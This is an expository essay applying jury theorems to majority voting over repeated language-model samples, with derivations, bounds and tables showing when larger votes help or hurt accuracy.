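In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) worked out exactly how reliable a large jury is when its evidence may be misleading. They contrast two kinds of jury. In the first, each new juror brings new, independent evidence, perhaps from viewing the crime scene at a different angle, and Condorcet's theorem can apply. In the second, all the jurors see the same evidence in the courtroom, so a larger jury has no more evidence than a smaller one. Dietrich and List think that most real juries, and many expert panels, are of the second kind.

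In the shared-evidence model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of each other and of the truth. The model also redefines competence to mean that, whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to agree with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but knows nothing beyond it.

Condorcet's reasoning then applies to whether jurors agree with the ideal observer, rather than whether they are correct. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1. But the ideal observer is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. So the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

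Let g be that probability, and suppose jurors agree with the ideal observer with the same probability p for all evidence. With P(n) from Condorcet's formula, the probability of a correct majority is

g · P(n) + (1 − g) · (1 − P(n)).

The second term covers juries that misread misleading evidence and so reach the truth by accident. With p = 0.7 and evidence that misleads one time in ten:

| Jurors | Condorcet's model | Shared evidence, g = 0.9 |
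|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.727 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.837 |
| 101 | above 0.9999 | 0.900 |

Even unanimity cannot overcome this limit. Let r be the probability of guilt before the trial, a the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and b the probability that it does so if the defendant is innocent. After a unanimous "guilty" vote from a very large jury, the probability of guilt is close to

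r · a / [r · a + (1 − r) · b].

With r = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this is 0.9. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 0.95 could never convict on such a vote. Dietrich and List remark that this holds even with ten million jurors.

### The weights and the prompt as shared evidence

All samples on a question share the same prompt and the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's probabilities for every next token. For a factual question, the causal chain resembles the one in the jury model. Facts influence what people write, their writing influences the weights through training, and the weights and prompt together determine the distribution from which every sample comes.

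The ideal observer is harder to apply to language models. The prompt for a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to find the answer, so an ideal reasoner would never be misled, and g would be 1. Models still get such problems wrong consistently. In the jury model's terms, the evidence is sound but the jurors are incompetent at reading it, so the theorem does not apply.

The translation works if we replace the ideal observer's verdict with the model's modal answer. On a yes-or-no question, each sample matches the modal answer with probability above one half by definition, unless the two answers are equally likely. As the number of samples grows, the majority converges on the modal answer, and its reliability over a set of questions converges on the share for which the modal answer is correct. Because this version assumes almost nothing about the model, it doesn't guarantee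 that the share is high. More samples can correct an unlucky batch but not a wrong modal answer, as with majority-vote labels in training.

A sample can be compared to a juror rereading an old file even though each sample, in a sense, reasons afresh. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and another run may try a different method or catch a mistake that the first run missed. Dietrich and List's jurors also each interpret the evidence for themselves. The chance that a run finds the right method is already part of p(x), and drawing another run does not change that chance.

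Althoubi compared the same weights with reasoning on and off, which separates the effect of reasoning on competence from its effect on the variety of errors. Reasoning improved competence, greatly reducing the share of problems on which most samples were wrong. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.297 to 0.487. The estimates for single comparisons are imprecise, and on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, most pairs of wrong answers still differed. Even so, the results do not support the idea that each sample becomes a new source of evidence because the model reasons afresh.

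Changing the prompt alters part of what the samples share. In a controlled test with four models and three benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings. In 11 of 12 settings, pairs with different wordings more often had one correct answer and one incorrect answer. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, this happened in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. Giving each sample its own wording would therefore stop one unlucky phrasing from misleading them all, though they would still share the weights. A sample that can search the web or run code may also find evidence that the other samples lack. If they all find the same misleading page, however, they again share a source of error.

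## Votes among more than two possible answers

Condorcet's threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. If a model is right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question, it gives the one wrong answer the other 70% of the time, and that answer wins the vote. On a question with a numerical answer, the same 70% can scatter over dozens of wrong numbers, each less common than the right one. The right answer then wins the vote even though most samples are wrong.

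*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that voting still works when each sample has only a p = 0.3 chance of being right, if the wrong answers are diverse. But p(x), the chance of a right answer to question x, does not by itself show how diverse the wrong answers are. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give the example of 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them correct. If nine of the 20 are drawn at random and put to a vote, the vote is right 20.5% of the time when the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time when they are all different. A log that records only whether each answer was right would be identical in both cases.

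### The plurality jury theorem

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to this situation. Their voters choose independently among k options, exactly one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability of choosing a given option. In place of competence, they assume only that a voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. They then prove two things:

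- For any number of voters, the correct option is more likely than any other option to win the plurality.
- As the number of voters grows, the probability that the correct option wins approaches 1.

The proof of the first result pairs each outcome in which a wrong option wins with the outcome in which that option and the correct one swap vote totals, so that the correct one wins. In the original outcome, the wrong option has a votes and the correct option has b. If a voter picks the correct option with probability u and the wrong one with probability v, the swapped outcome is (u/v)ᵃ⁻ᵇ times as probable as the original. Since u is larger than v and a is larger than b, this ratio is above 1, so the outcome in which the correct option wins is the more probable of the two.

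List and Goodin point out that doing better than chance, meaning better than 1/k with k options, is enough only if voters' errors fall equally on all the wrong options. People sometimes leave out this condition when they summarise the theorem. A voter who is right with probability below 1/k must choose some wrong option more often than the correct one, and a voter who is right more than half the time cannot. Between 1/k and one half, the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. This range runs from 25% to 50% on a four-option question, and it starts close to zero on a question with an open numerical answer.

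List and Goodin also calculated how often the correct option wins outright in groups of different sizes. Some of their results are below, with the correct option's probability first in each row. The margin is the gap between that probability and the largest of the others.

| Probabilities of the options | Margin | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
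| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.407 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.653 | 0.812 | 0.980 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 | about 1 |

The second row shows that the correct option can be more likely to win than any other option and still be unlikely to win. With 11 voters, it wins outright only 26.8% of the time, less often than a single voter chooses it, partly because List and Goodin count a tie as a failure. Even with 301 voters, it wins only 40.7% of the time.

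A vote can be much more accurate when errors are split among several wrong options. With 51 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the correct option wins 55.7% of the time if all the errors go to one wrong option, but 97.2% of the time if each voter picks one wrong option 25% of the time and another 24% of the time.

Other voting rules can do better than plurality. List and Goodin considered 51 voters who each had a 0.40 probability of choosing the correct option and a 0.30 probability of choosing each of two wrong ones. Plurality picked the correct option 66.6% of the time, and the Borda count, which awards points for every place in a voter's ranking, picked it 76.0% of the time. But these rules need each voter to rank all the options, whereas a sample ordinarily contains one answer. The size of the advantage is also only illustrative, because List and Goodin had to assume a particular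 way of generating the rankings.

Voting over samples also requires recognising when two answers are the same. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, writing it as "1/2" in 16% of samples and as "0.5" in 14%. If a wrong answer appears in 20% of samples, a program that compares the text literally will choose it over the correct one. The theorem applies to answers after a program has merged such variants. Voting does not work for tasks such as essay writing, where hardly any two samples match.

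### The vote margin and the modal answer

For samples from a language model, the theorem's condition depends on each question's vote margin, which is the model's probability of giving the correct answer minus its probability of giving the most likely wrong answer. With only two possible answers, the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct answer, so it is positive exactly when p is above one half. With more answers, it can be positive at much lower values of p. For example, a model that gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1 has a margin of 0.2.

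Suppose the model's modal answer has probability q, its next most likely answer has probability r, and the gap between these probabilities is g = q − r. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. Eventually every share is within less than g/2 of that probability. The modal answer's share is then above q − g/2, and every other answer's share is below r + g/2. These bounds are equal, so the modal answer wins.

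This argument applies whichever answer is correct. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the vote is right approaches 1 if the vote margin is positive, meaning the modal answer is correct, and 0 if the margin is negative, meaning some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. Bay and Yearick prove the same result. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the modal answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. Accuracy can rise or fall as it approaches this limit.

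The plurality theorem therefore weakens Condorcet's condition, but the new condition must still hold on the question being asked.

### How quickly the vote settles

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give bounds on how fast this happens in both directions. Let u be the probability of the correct answer, v the probability of the likeliest wrong answer, and m the number of different answers the model might give. If u is larger than v, then after n samples

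P(the vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1) · [1 − (√u − √v)²]ⁿ.

If v is larger than u, then

P(the vote is right) ≤ [1 − (√v − √u)²]ⁿ.

Both bounds shrink exponentially as n grows, and they hold however the program breaks ties. Li and Long build on work by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan for the first bound. They add the second to show that when the modal answer is wrong, voting converges on it by the same mechanism.

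To derive the first bound, compare the correct answer with a single wrong answer that has probability w. Score each sample +1 if it gives that wrong answer, −1 if it gives the correct one and 0 otherwise. The wrong answer can tie or beat the correct one only if the total score S is at least 0. For any number t of at least 1, tˢ is then at least 1, so the probability of this happening is no larger than the average value of tˢ. Because the samples are independent, that average is

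[1 − u − w + w·t + u/t]ⁿ.

The bracket is smallest when t = √(u/w), where it equals 1 − (√u − √w)². This minimum is largest for the wrong answer closest in probability to the correct one, which has w = v. The vote can go wrong only if at least one of the m − 1 wrong answers ties or beats the correct one, so multiplying the bound for the closest wrong answer by m − 1 bounds the probability that the vote goes wrong.

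The second bound lacks the factor m − 1 because it needs only one comparison. When the correct answer is not modal, it can win only if it gets at least as many votes as the modal answer.

For a model that gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1, (√0.3 − √0.1)² is about 0.0536, so the bound on the plurality vote's probability of error after n samples is 7 × 0.9464ⁿ. This is about 0.21 at 64 samples and 0.006 at 128. The bound is loose for small samples, and below 36 samples it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A normal approximation gives an actual error probability closer to 3% at 64 samples. In contrast, the chance that the correct answer gets more than half of 64 votes is below one in a thousand.

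If all the errors instead go to one wrong answer, the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7. The model's accuracy is unchanged, but the vote over 64 samples is right with a probability of at most 0.4%.

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, show that

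n ≥ 2 · ln(1/δ) / margin²

is enough to keep the probability of error at or below δ when the margin is positive. For a 5% error, this means about 150 samples at a margin of 0.2, 600 at 0.1 and 15,000 at 0.02. They also show that some order of 1/margin² is unavoidable in the worst case: with that many samples or fewer, there are questions on which the vote still fails with a probability that does not shrink as the margin does.

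After n samples, the correct answer's expected lead is n times the margin, while random variation in the lead is of order √n. The expected lead clearly exceeds the variation only when n is well above 1/margin², which is why the margin is squared. If a checker could recognise the correct answer, about 1/margin samples would be enough, because the answer would need to appear only once.

Scattered errors also reduce the number of samples needed at a given margin, because there is less random variation when the two leading answers have small probabilities. In the example with seven wrong answers, Li and Long's bound, which accounts for this, guarantees an error of at most 5% after 90 samples, compared with 150 from the general formula.

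### How often the errors scatter enough

How much the weaker condition matters in practice depends on how many questions have a positive margin but a p(x) below one half. This number cannot be computed from many benchmark logs because they record only whether each sample was right or wrong. Gui and colleagues calculated the full range of voting accuracies consistent with such logs, using 1.4 million stored answers, some from recent reasoning models. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the range narrowed by more than half when they also took into account the number of options and the number of unusable responses. The number of options helps narrow the range because it limits how many different wrong answers the samples can be spread across.

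In Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 log, which includes the sampled answers, the correct answer had a majority on 20% of the problems and was the most common answer on 45%. So on more than half of the problems that the vote got right, most samples were wrong and Condorcet's original condition did not hold.

The wrong samples could be spread over many different answers. Bay and Yearick measured the spread with the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. This number equals k when a model spreads its samples equally over k answers, and is lower when some of the k are more common than others. It was about thirteen for the median problem. It is 6.25 in the example with a correct answer at 0.3 and seven wrong ones at 0.1 each.

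On the other problems, the wrong answers were not scattered enough for the correct answer to win. The correct answer appeared at least once in 256 samples on 88% of all the problems, so on about 43% it appeared but still lost. The model is also very small and usually wrong. For a model that is usually right, the distinction between majority and plurality can matter on fewer questions.

Li and Long's counts come from two somewhat stronger models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they sampled nine times on each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen. Most of these were problems on which the correct answer never appeared at all:

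| Result of nine samples | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the lead | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Tied for the lead | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Appeared but lost | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Never appeared | 21.8% | 20.6% |

Nine samples are too few to identify the modal answer reliably when the margin is small, so these figures only approximate the shares of problems with a negative margin. Li and Long also stopped each sample at 1,024 tokens, which could cut off a long solution before it reached an answer. The same models would probably do better with a higher limit.

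Ma and Zhang's results for newer reasoning models on recent contest problems show a similar pattern. Their figures imply that the correct answer appeared among the samples but did not win the vote in about 9% of cases.

### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

Wang and colleagues expected mistakes to scatter. Althoubi tested this in the comparison of the same weights with reasoning on and off.

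The test measures how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the probability that two of them chosen at random match is

the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)] over all the wrong answers.

For example, if five samples are wrong and three of them say 12, one says 15 and one says 20, the probability is 6/20, or 0.3. Althoubi calculated it for every question with at least two wrong samples out of eight, and then averaged over questions. This average is the figure that rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The results for the larger model, Qwen3-32B, show this alongside the fall in the number of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right:

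| Benchmark | Two wrong answers match: off | On | Fewer than half right: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

AMC and AIME are mathematics contests with open answers. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten, so wrong answers on these two benchmarks match by chance more often than on the contests.

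A model makes mistakes on fewer and harder questions with reasoning on, and wrong answers to those questions may be more likely to match in either mode. To check whether this explained the difference, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. One comparison was excluded because it had only seven such questions. In all nine others, the probability of a match was still higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before the restriction.

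The evidence lies in the consistent direction of the differences, since only six of the ten original differences and four of the nine restricted ones have confidence intervals that exclude zero. The comparisons also share two models, so they are not ten independent experiments. But harder questions do not seem to explain the pattern.

More similar errors should make it harder for a correct answer to win with a minority of the votes. Althoubi looked at questions on which one to three of the eight samples were right. With reasoning off, the vote got 13.0% of these right for Qwen3-8B and 20.1% for Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, it got 6.7% and 14.9%. There were too few such questions to firmly establish a difference between the two modes. In both modes, the vote was usually wrong when only a minority of the samples were right.

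Reasoning has two effects on the benefit from voting, and they roughly cancel. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors on average, both for the four reasoning models in Althoubi's study and for the four without reasoning. Reasoning raises p(x) above one half on many questions, and on those it no longer matters how the errors are spread over the wrong answers. On the questions that remain difficult, the errors fall on fewer different answers, which is closer to Condorcet's two-answer case. The weaker condition of the plurality theorem therefore probably adds less for reasoning models than it did for Bay and Yearick's small model.

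One way to try to overturn a wrong modal answer is to give more weight to confident samples. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than counting every vote equally. The weighted vote agreed with the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

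### Wrong agreement in newer models

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a wrong answer wins the vote, using five newer openly available models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families. They asked whether strong agreement on a wrong answer requires dependence between samples, or whether independent draws from a lopsided distribution can produce it.

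Each model answered every question from GPQA-Diamond and AIME in four runs of 32 samples. For each run that a wrong answer won, the other three runs provided an estimate of how often the model gives each answer to that question. Independent votes were then simulated with those probabilities. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, the simulated votes that a wrong answer won reproduced practically all of the agreement observed in the real ones. Samples from these models therefore agree on a wrong answer because the model has a stable preference for it (a negative vote margin), not because the samples are dependent.

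The result was different for GPT-4.1, where the simulation accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. But those data came from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which collected runs that members of a graduate course had submitted separately, without a record of the exact model version or settings. If conditions differed between runs, samples from the same run would share an influence that samples from other runs did not. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's preferences vary from run to run, the simulation more than made up the shortfall. They cannot tell whether the difference comes from GPT-4.1 or from how its answers were collected.

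The open models are recent but did poorly on these questions. On AIME, four of the five were right in at most 5.4% of samples, and the best was right in 22.2%. The study therefore explains how wrong votes arise when a model does poorly, but it does not measure how often stronger models have a negative margin.

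## Why more samples can leave the majority no more reliable, or less

When a question has only two possible answers, adding samples pushes the vote's accuracy on it towards 1 if p(x) is above one half and towards 0 if p(x) is below. Most large collections of questions contain both kinds, so average accuracy rises only if the gains on some questions outweigh the losses on others. This balance can change as the number of samples grows.

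### What two more votes are worth

As with Condorcet's jury, two votes added to an odd number n can change the result only if the earlier votes stood one apart. They change the vote's accuracy on a question by

C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ · (2p − 1).

Here p is p(x), and m is (n + 1)/2, the smallest majority. Over a collection of questions, average accuracy changes by the average of this expression. C(n, m) is the same for every question, so average accuracy rises if the average of [p(1 − p)]ᵐ · (2p − 1) is positive and falls if it is negative.

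The table shows how many percentage points two more votes add to the majority's accuracy. If they add some amount on a question with accuracy p, they subtract exactly that amount on a question with accuracy 1 − p.

| p | From 1 to 3 samples | From 11 to 13 | From 101 to 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.20 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 4.80 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 2.48 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

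When p = 0.9, the first two extra votes bring the largest gain, and the result is practically settled after eleven votes. More votes can still improve the result considerably at that point if p = 0.6. The difference arises because the gain depends on p(1 − p) raised to the power m. Since p(1 − p) is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.24 at p = 0.6, its powers shrink much faster at p = 0.9.

Adding two votes to n changes majority accuracy most on questions where single-sample accuracy is 1/(2√(n + 2)) above or below one half. That distance is 0.29 when n = 1, 0.14 when n = 11 and 0.05 when n = 101. With many samples, whether average accuracy rises or falls therefore depends on the questions closest to one half. If more of them lie just below one half than just above it, adding votes lowers average accuracy, however well the model does on the other questions.

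### A collection on which accuracy rises and then falls

Suppose a model has accuracy 0.9 on 60% of questions and 0.4 on the other 40%, so its average accuracy is 0.70. The last column shows what Condorcet's formula gives for a voter who is right 70% of the time on every question.

| Samples | Questions at 0.9 | Questions at 0.4 | Average | Condorcet, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
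| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.724 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.722 | 0.837 |
| 11 | above 0.999 | 0.247 | 0.698 | 0.922 |
| 101 | above 0.9999 | about 0.02 | about 0.61 | above 0.9999 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 1 |

Going from one sample to three raises overall accuracy by 0.6 × 0.072 = 0.043 on the easier questions and lowers it by 0.4 × 0.048 = 0.019 on the harder ones. Going from three to five adds 0.012 and subtracts 0.014, and every later pair of samples also subtracts more than it adds. A majority vote over eleven samples is slightly less accurate than a single sample and takes eleven times as much compute. Someone who knew only the average accuracy of 0.70 and trusted the classical formula would expect that vote to be right 92% of the time.

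Using an average in this way also gives poor predictions on real data. Zhang and colleagues simulated votes on GPQA-Diamond, giving every question GPT-4.1's average accuracy and spreading errors evenly over the wrong options. In three of four sets of runs, the simulation predicted that a wrong answer would win at most 0.6% of the votes, and in the fourth 8.8%. Wrong answers actually won between 42% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to pooling easy and hard questions, and in their main simulations they give each question its own accuracy.

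The decline can also be too slow to notice. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine voters who are right with probability 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right about 71% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls to about 63% with 1,001 voters and 51% with 10,001, and approaches 50% as more voters are added. A tester who stopped at a hundred samples might mistake the small drop for noise.

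### Where the curve ends

With two possible answers, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit as votes are added. This limit is the share of questions with p(x) above one half, plus half the share with p(x) exactly one half, where the majority of an odd number of votes is right half the time by symmetry. The limit does not depend on how far p(x) is from one half on the other questions, so a model's average accuracy is a poor predictor of it.

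Even when the average accuracy and the correlation between samples are both known, majority-vote accuracy can approach different limits as samples are added. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the exact range of limits compatible with the average accuracy and the average of p(x)², the chance that two samples on the same question are both right. A tester can estimate both averages from two samples per labelled question.

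In the mixture above, these numbers are 0.70 and 0.55. By the paper's formula, the limiting accuracy could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1. Suppose the model answers 40% of questions correctly every time and has an accuracy very close to one half on each of the other 60%. Both numbers are practically the same as in the mixture, but the limit is 1 if the accuracy on those other questions is just above one half and 0.4 if it is just below. Telling these cases apart takes many samples per question.

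On real benchmarks with open answers, where the correct answer needs only a plurality to win, accuracy often rises with more samples and then levels off. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama-3-8B answered 77% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems correctly with single samples, and voting levelled off at 87%. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 93% with single samples to 97% with voting. The much smaller model they tested on MATH-500 levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, and the other 192 samples changed its accuracy little.

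*Best-of-∞* (2025) takes the limit of majority voting as its target and proposes approximating it by sampling each question only until the evidence for a leading answer is strong enough. This takes fewer samples than drawing a large fixed number. But if accuracy peaks early, approximating the limit gives lower accuracy than stopping at the peak. In the mixture, accuracy is 0.724 with three samples and 0.60 in the limit.

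### A condition under which larger votes do no worse

Dietrich and Spiekermann looked for a premise that would rule out such declines without implying that large groups are infallible. They keep the assumption that votes are independent once the problem is fixed, and that all voters have the same accuracy on a given problem. Samples from one model meet both conditions. In place of Condorcet's competence premise, they require that accuracy tends to exceed one half in the following sense:

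- For every e between 0 and 1/2, problems on which accuracy is 1/2 + e are at least as common as problems on which it is 1/2 − e.

Problems that a voter gets right with probability 0.6 must be at least as common as problems a voter gets right with probability 0.4, problems at 0.9 at least as common as problems at 0.1, and so on. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, under this condition, the probability of a correct majority never falls as the group grows. That probability converges to the limit given above, which is below 1 unless voters are competent on practically every problem.

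The proof is short with the formula for two more votes. Let w(p) be the share of questions with accuracy p, and group each accuracy above one half with its mirror image, 1 − p. The gain at p and the loss at 1 − p are the same size, so the average change is

C(n, m) · the sum of [w(p) − w(1 − p)] · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ · (2p − 1), over all p above 1/2.

The premise makes the first bracket zero or positive, and every other factor is also zero or positive, so the sum cannot be negative. Questions at exactly one half add nothing. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the same idea but pair the majority's accuracies rather than the changes in them. The limit follows from applying the law of large numbers to each question separately.

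Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong also add nothing to the sum, because p(1 − p) is zero for them. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore show that the comparison between accuracies of 1 and 0 can be dropped. Even if a model always gets a fifth of all questions wrong, every added pair of votes can still make the majority more reliable on the rest.

The mixture of 0.9 and 0.4 violates the premise at e = 0.1, since 40% of its questions are at 0.4 and none are at 0.6. Its surplus of questions at 0.9 over questions at 0.1 helps only for the first few votes. If the easier 60% of questions were at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the premise would hold. Average accuracy would start lower, at 0.52, and climb to 0.60, the same limit that the original mixture falls to. Improving a model on questions it already usually gets right can therefore make majority accuracy fall rather than rise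 as votes are added, even though accuracy at any given number of votes is no lower than before.

The premise is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose accuracy is 0.6 on 70% of questions and 0.1 on the other 30%. The premise fails at e = 0.4, and the average accuracy is 0.45. Yet each added pair of votes raises the average, which climbs toward 0.70. Because 0.1 is far below one half, accuracy on the 30% can fall only a little further, and nearly all of that fall happens within the first few added votes.

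Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that good experts find more problems easy than difficult, and that two-level examples like theirs are artificial because competence usually varies over the whole range. This supports the claim that competence is above one half on more questions than it is below, but the theorem's premise requires that comparison to hold at every distance from one half. A distribution spread over the whole range can also fail this requirement. A language model could answer most questions almost perfectly and still have slightly more questions at 0.45 than at 0.55. Because of those questions, once there were enough samples, adding more would lower the majority's accuracy.

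The reliability of large votes also depends on which questions they are used for. Suppose a user accepts the first answer when a few samples agree and takes a large vote only when they disagree. The large votes then fall mostly on questions with p(x) in the middle of the range, where a good overall record is weak evidence that the majority is right.

A tester with labelled questions can look for violations of the premise. If the model answers each question 16 times and the premise holds, questions with nine right answers should be at least as common as questions with seven, apart from chance. The same should hold for ten and six, eleven and five, and so on. If questions with the lower count are clearly more common, the premise is false for that collection.

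### Rising and falling curves in earlier work

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem in voting over language-model answers in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They call a question easy if a vote over infinitely many samples would be right, and difficult if it would be wrong. They analysed a collection of questions with two possible answers, where a single sample is right with probability p₁ above one half on a share α of the questions and with probability p₂ below one half on the rest.

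The formula for two more votes gives the possible shapes of the curve. The vote improves for as long as

α · (2p₁ − 1) · [p₁(1 − p₁)]ᵐ is larger than (1 − α) · (1 − 2p₂) · [p₂(1 − p₂)]ᵐ.

At m = 1, this comparison shows whether going from one sample to three helps. As m grows, the side with the probability closer to one half eventually becomes larger. That probability is p₂, for the difficult questions, if p₁ + p₂ is above 1, and p₁, for the easy ones, if the sum is below 1.

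| | Three samples beat one | One sample beats three |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ above 1 | Rises, then falls | Only falls |
| p₁ + p₂ below 1 | Only rises | Falls, then rises |

If p₁ + p₂ = 1, adding samples raises the majority's accuracy on easy questions by as much as it lowers accuracy on hard ones, so the vote improves at every size if easy questions are more common.

The conditions in Chen and colleagues' theorem differ from these and are wrong. Their proof assumes that p₁(1 − p₁) is larger than p₂(1 − p₂) when p₁ + p₂ is above 1, but it is smaller. Under their conditions, accuracy in the mixture of 0.9 and 0.4 would keep rising indefinitely as samples are added. The version published at NeurIPS repeats the error. Their simulations, however, agree with the table above. Accuracy rose and then fell with p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4, and fell and then rose with p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.1.

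Their formula for the best number of samples is correct for curves that rise and then fall. Setting the two sides of the comparison equal and solving for 2m gives

2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model's independent samples are each correct with probability 0.9 on 60% of questions and 0.4 on the rest. For odd n, going from n to n + 2 samples raises the majority's average accuracy only if n + 1 is less than 2 · ln 6 / ln 2.67, or about 3.65. Going from one sample to three therefore raises accuracy, but going from three to five lowers it, so the best odd number of samples is three.

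Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice versions of four benchmarks. One of them, AVeriTeC, asks whether the evidence about a claim supports it, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. On its 500 claims, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased from 2 to 1,000. For one difficult claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples was bound to be wrong. Accuracy also rose and then fell on high-school physics questions, 53% of which were easy by the paper's definition.

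They also fitted a curve to each question's results at six sample sizes between 2 and 100, and the averaged curves closely predicted the vote's accuracy at other sizes. A developer could choose a sample size this way, but only with an answer key for a set of similar questions. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and with newer models the vote's accuracy will peak at other sample sizes or not at all. The explanation still applies because it depends only on how p(x) varies across questions.

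### How most questions can lose while the average rises

Bahuguna counted the individual questions that voting harms, where Chen and colleagues had looked at the average. Besides Qwen2.5-7B, the study tested another small model, Llama-3-8B, on the same 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, again with 64 samples per question. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 of the questions and published them, with thresholds, before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least 33% of questions. On those 151 questions it did so on 60.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.6% for Llama-3-8B. The results for all 198 were similar:

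| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question, in points | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question, in points | 66 | 70 |

A larger vote can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains can be much larger than the losses. Suppose that on six questions out of ten the model is right 20% of the time and one wrong answer is more common. On the other four it is right 50% of the time and the correct answer is the most common. A single sample is right 32% of the time on average. With a very large vote, accuracy falls by 20 points on each of the first six questions and rises by 50 points on each of the other four, so average accuracy rises to 40%.

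With four options, the loss is at most 50 points, because a correct answer that loses the vote had at most half of the samples. The gain is at most 75 points, because a correct answer that wins had at least a quarter of them. Bahuguna's largest losses and gains come close to these limits.

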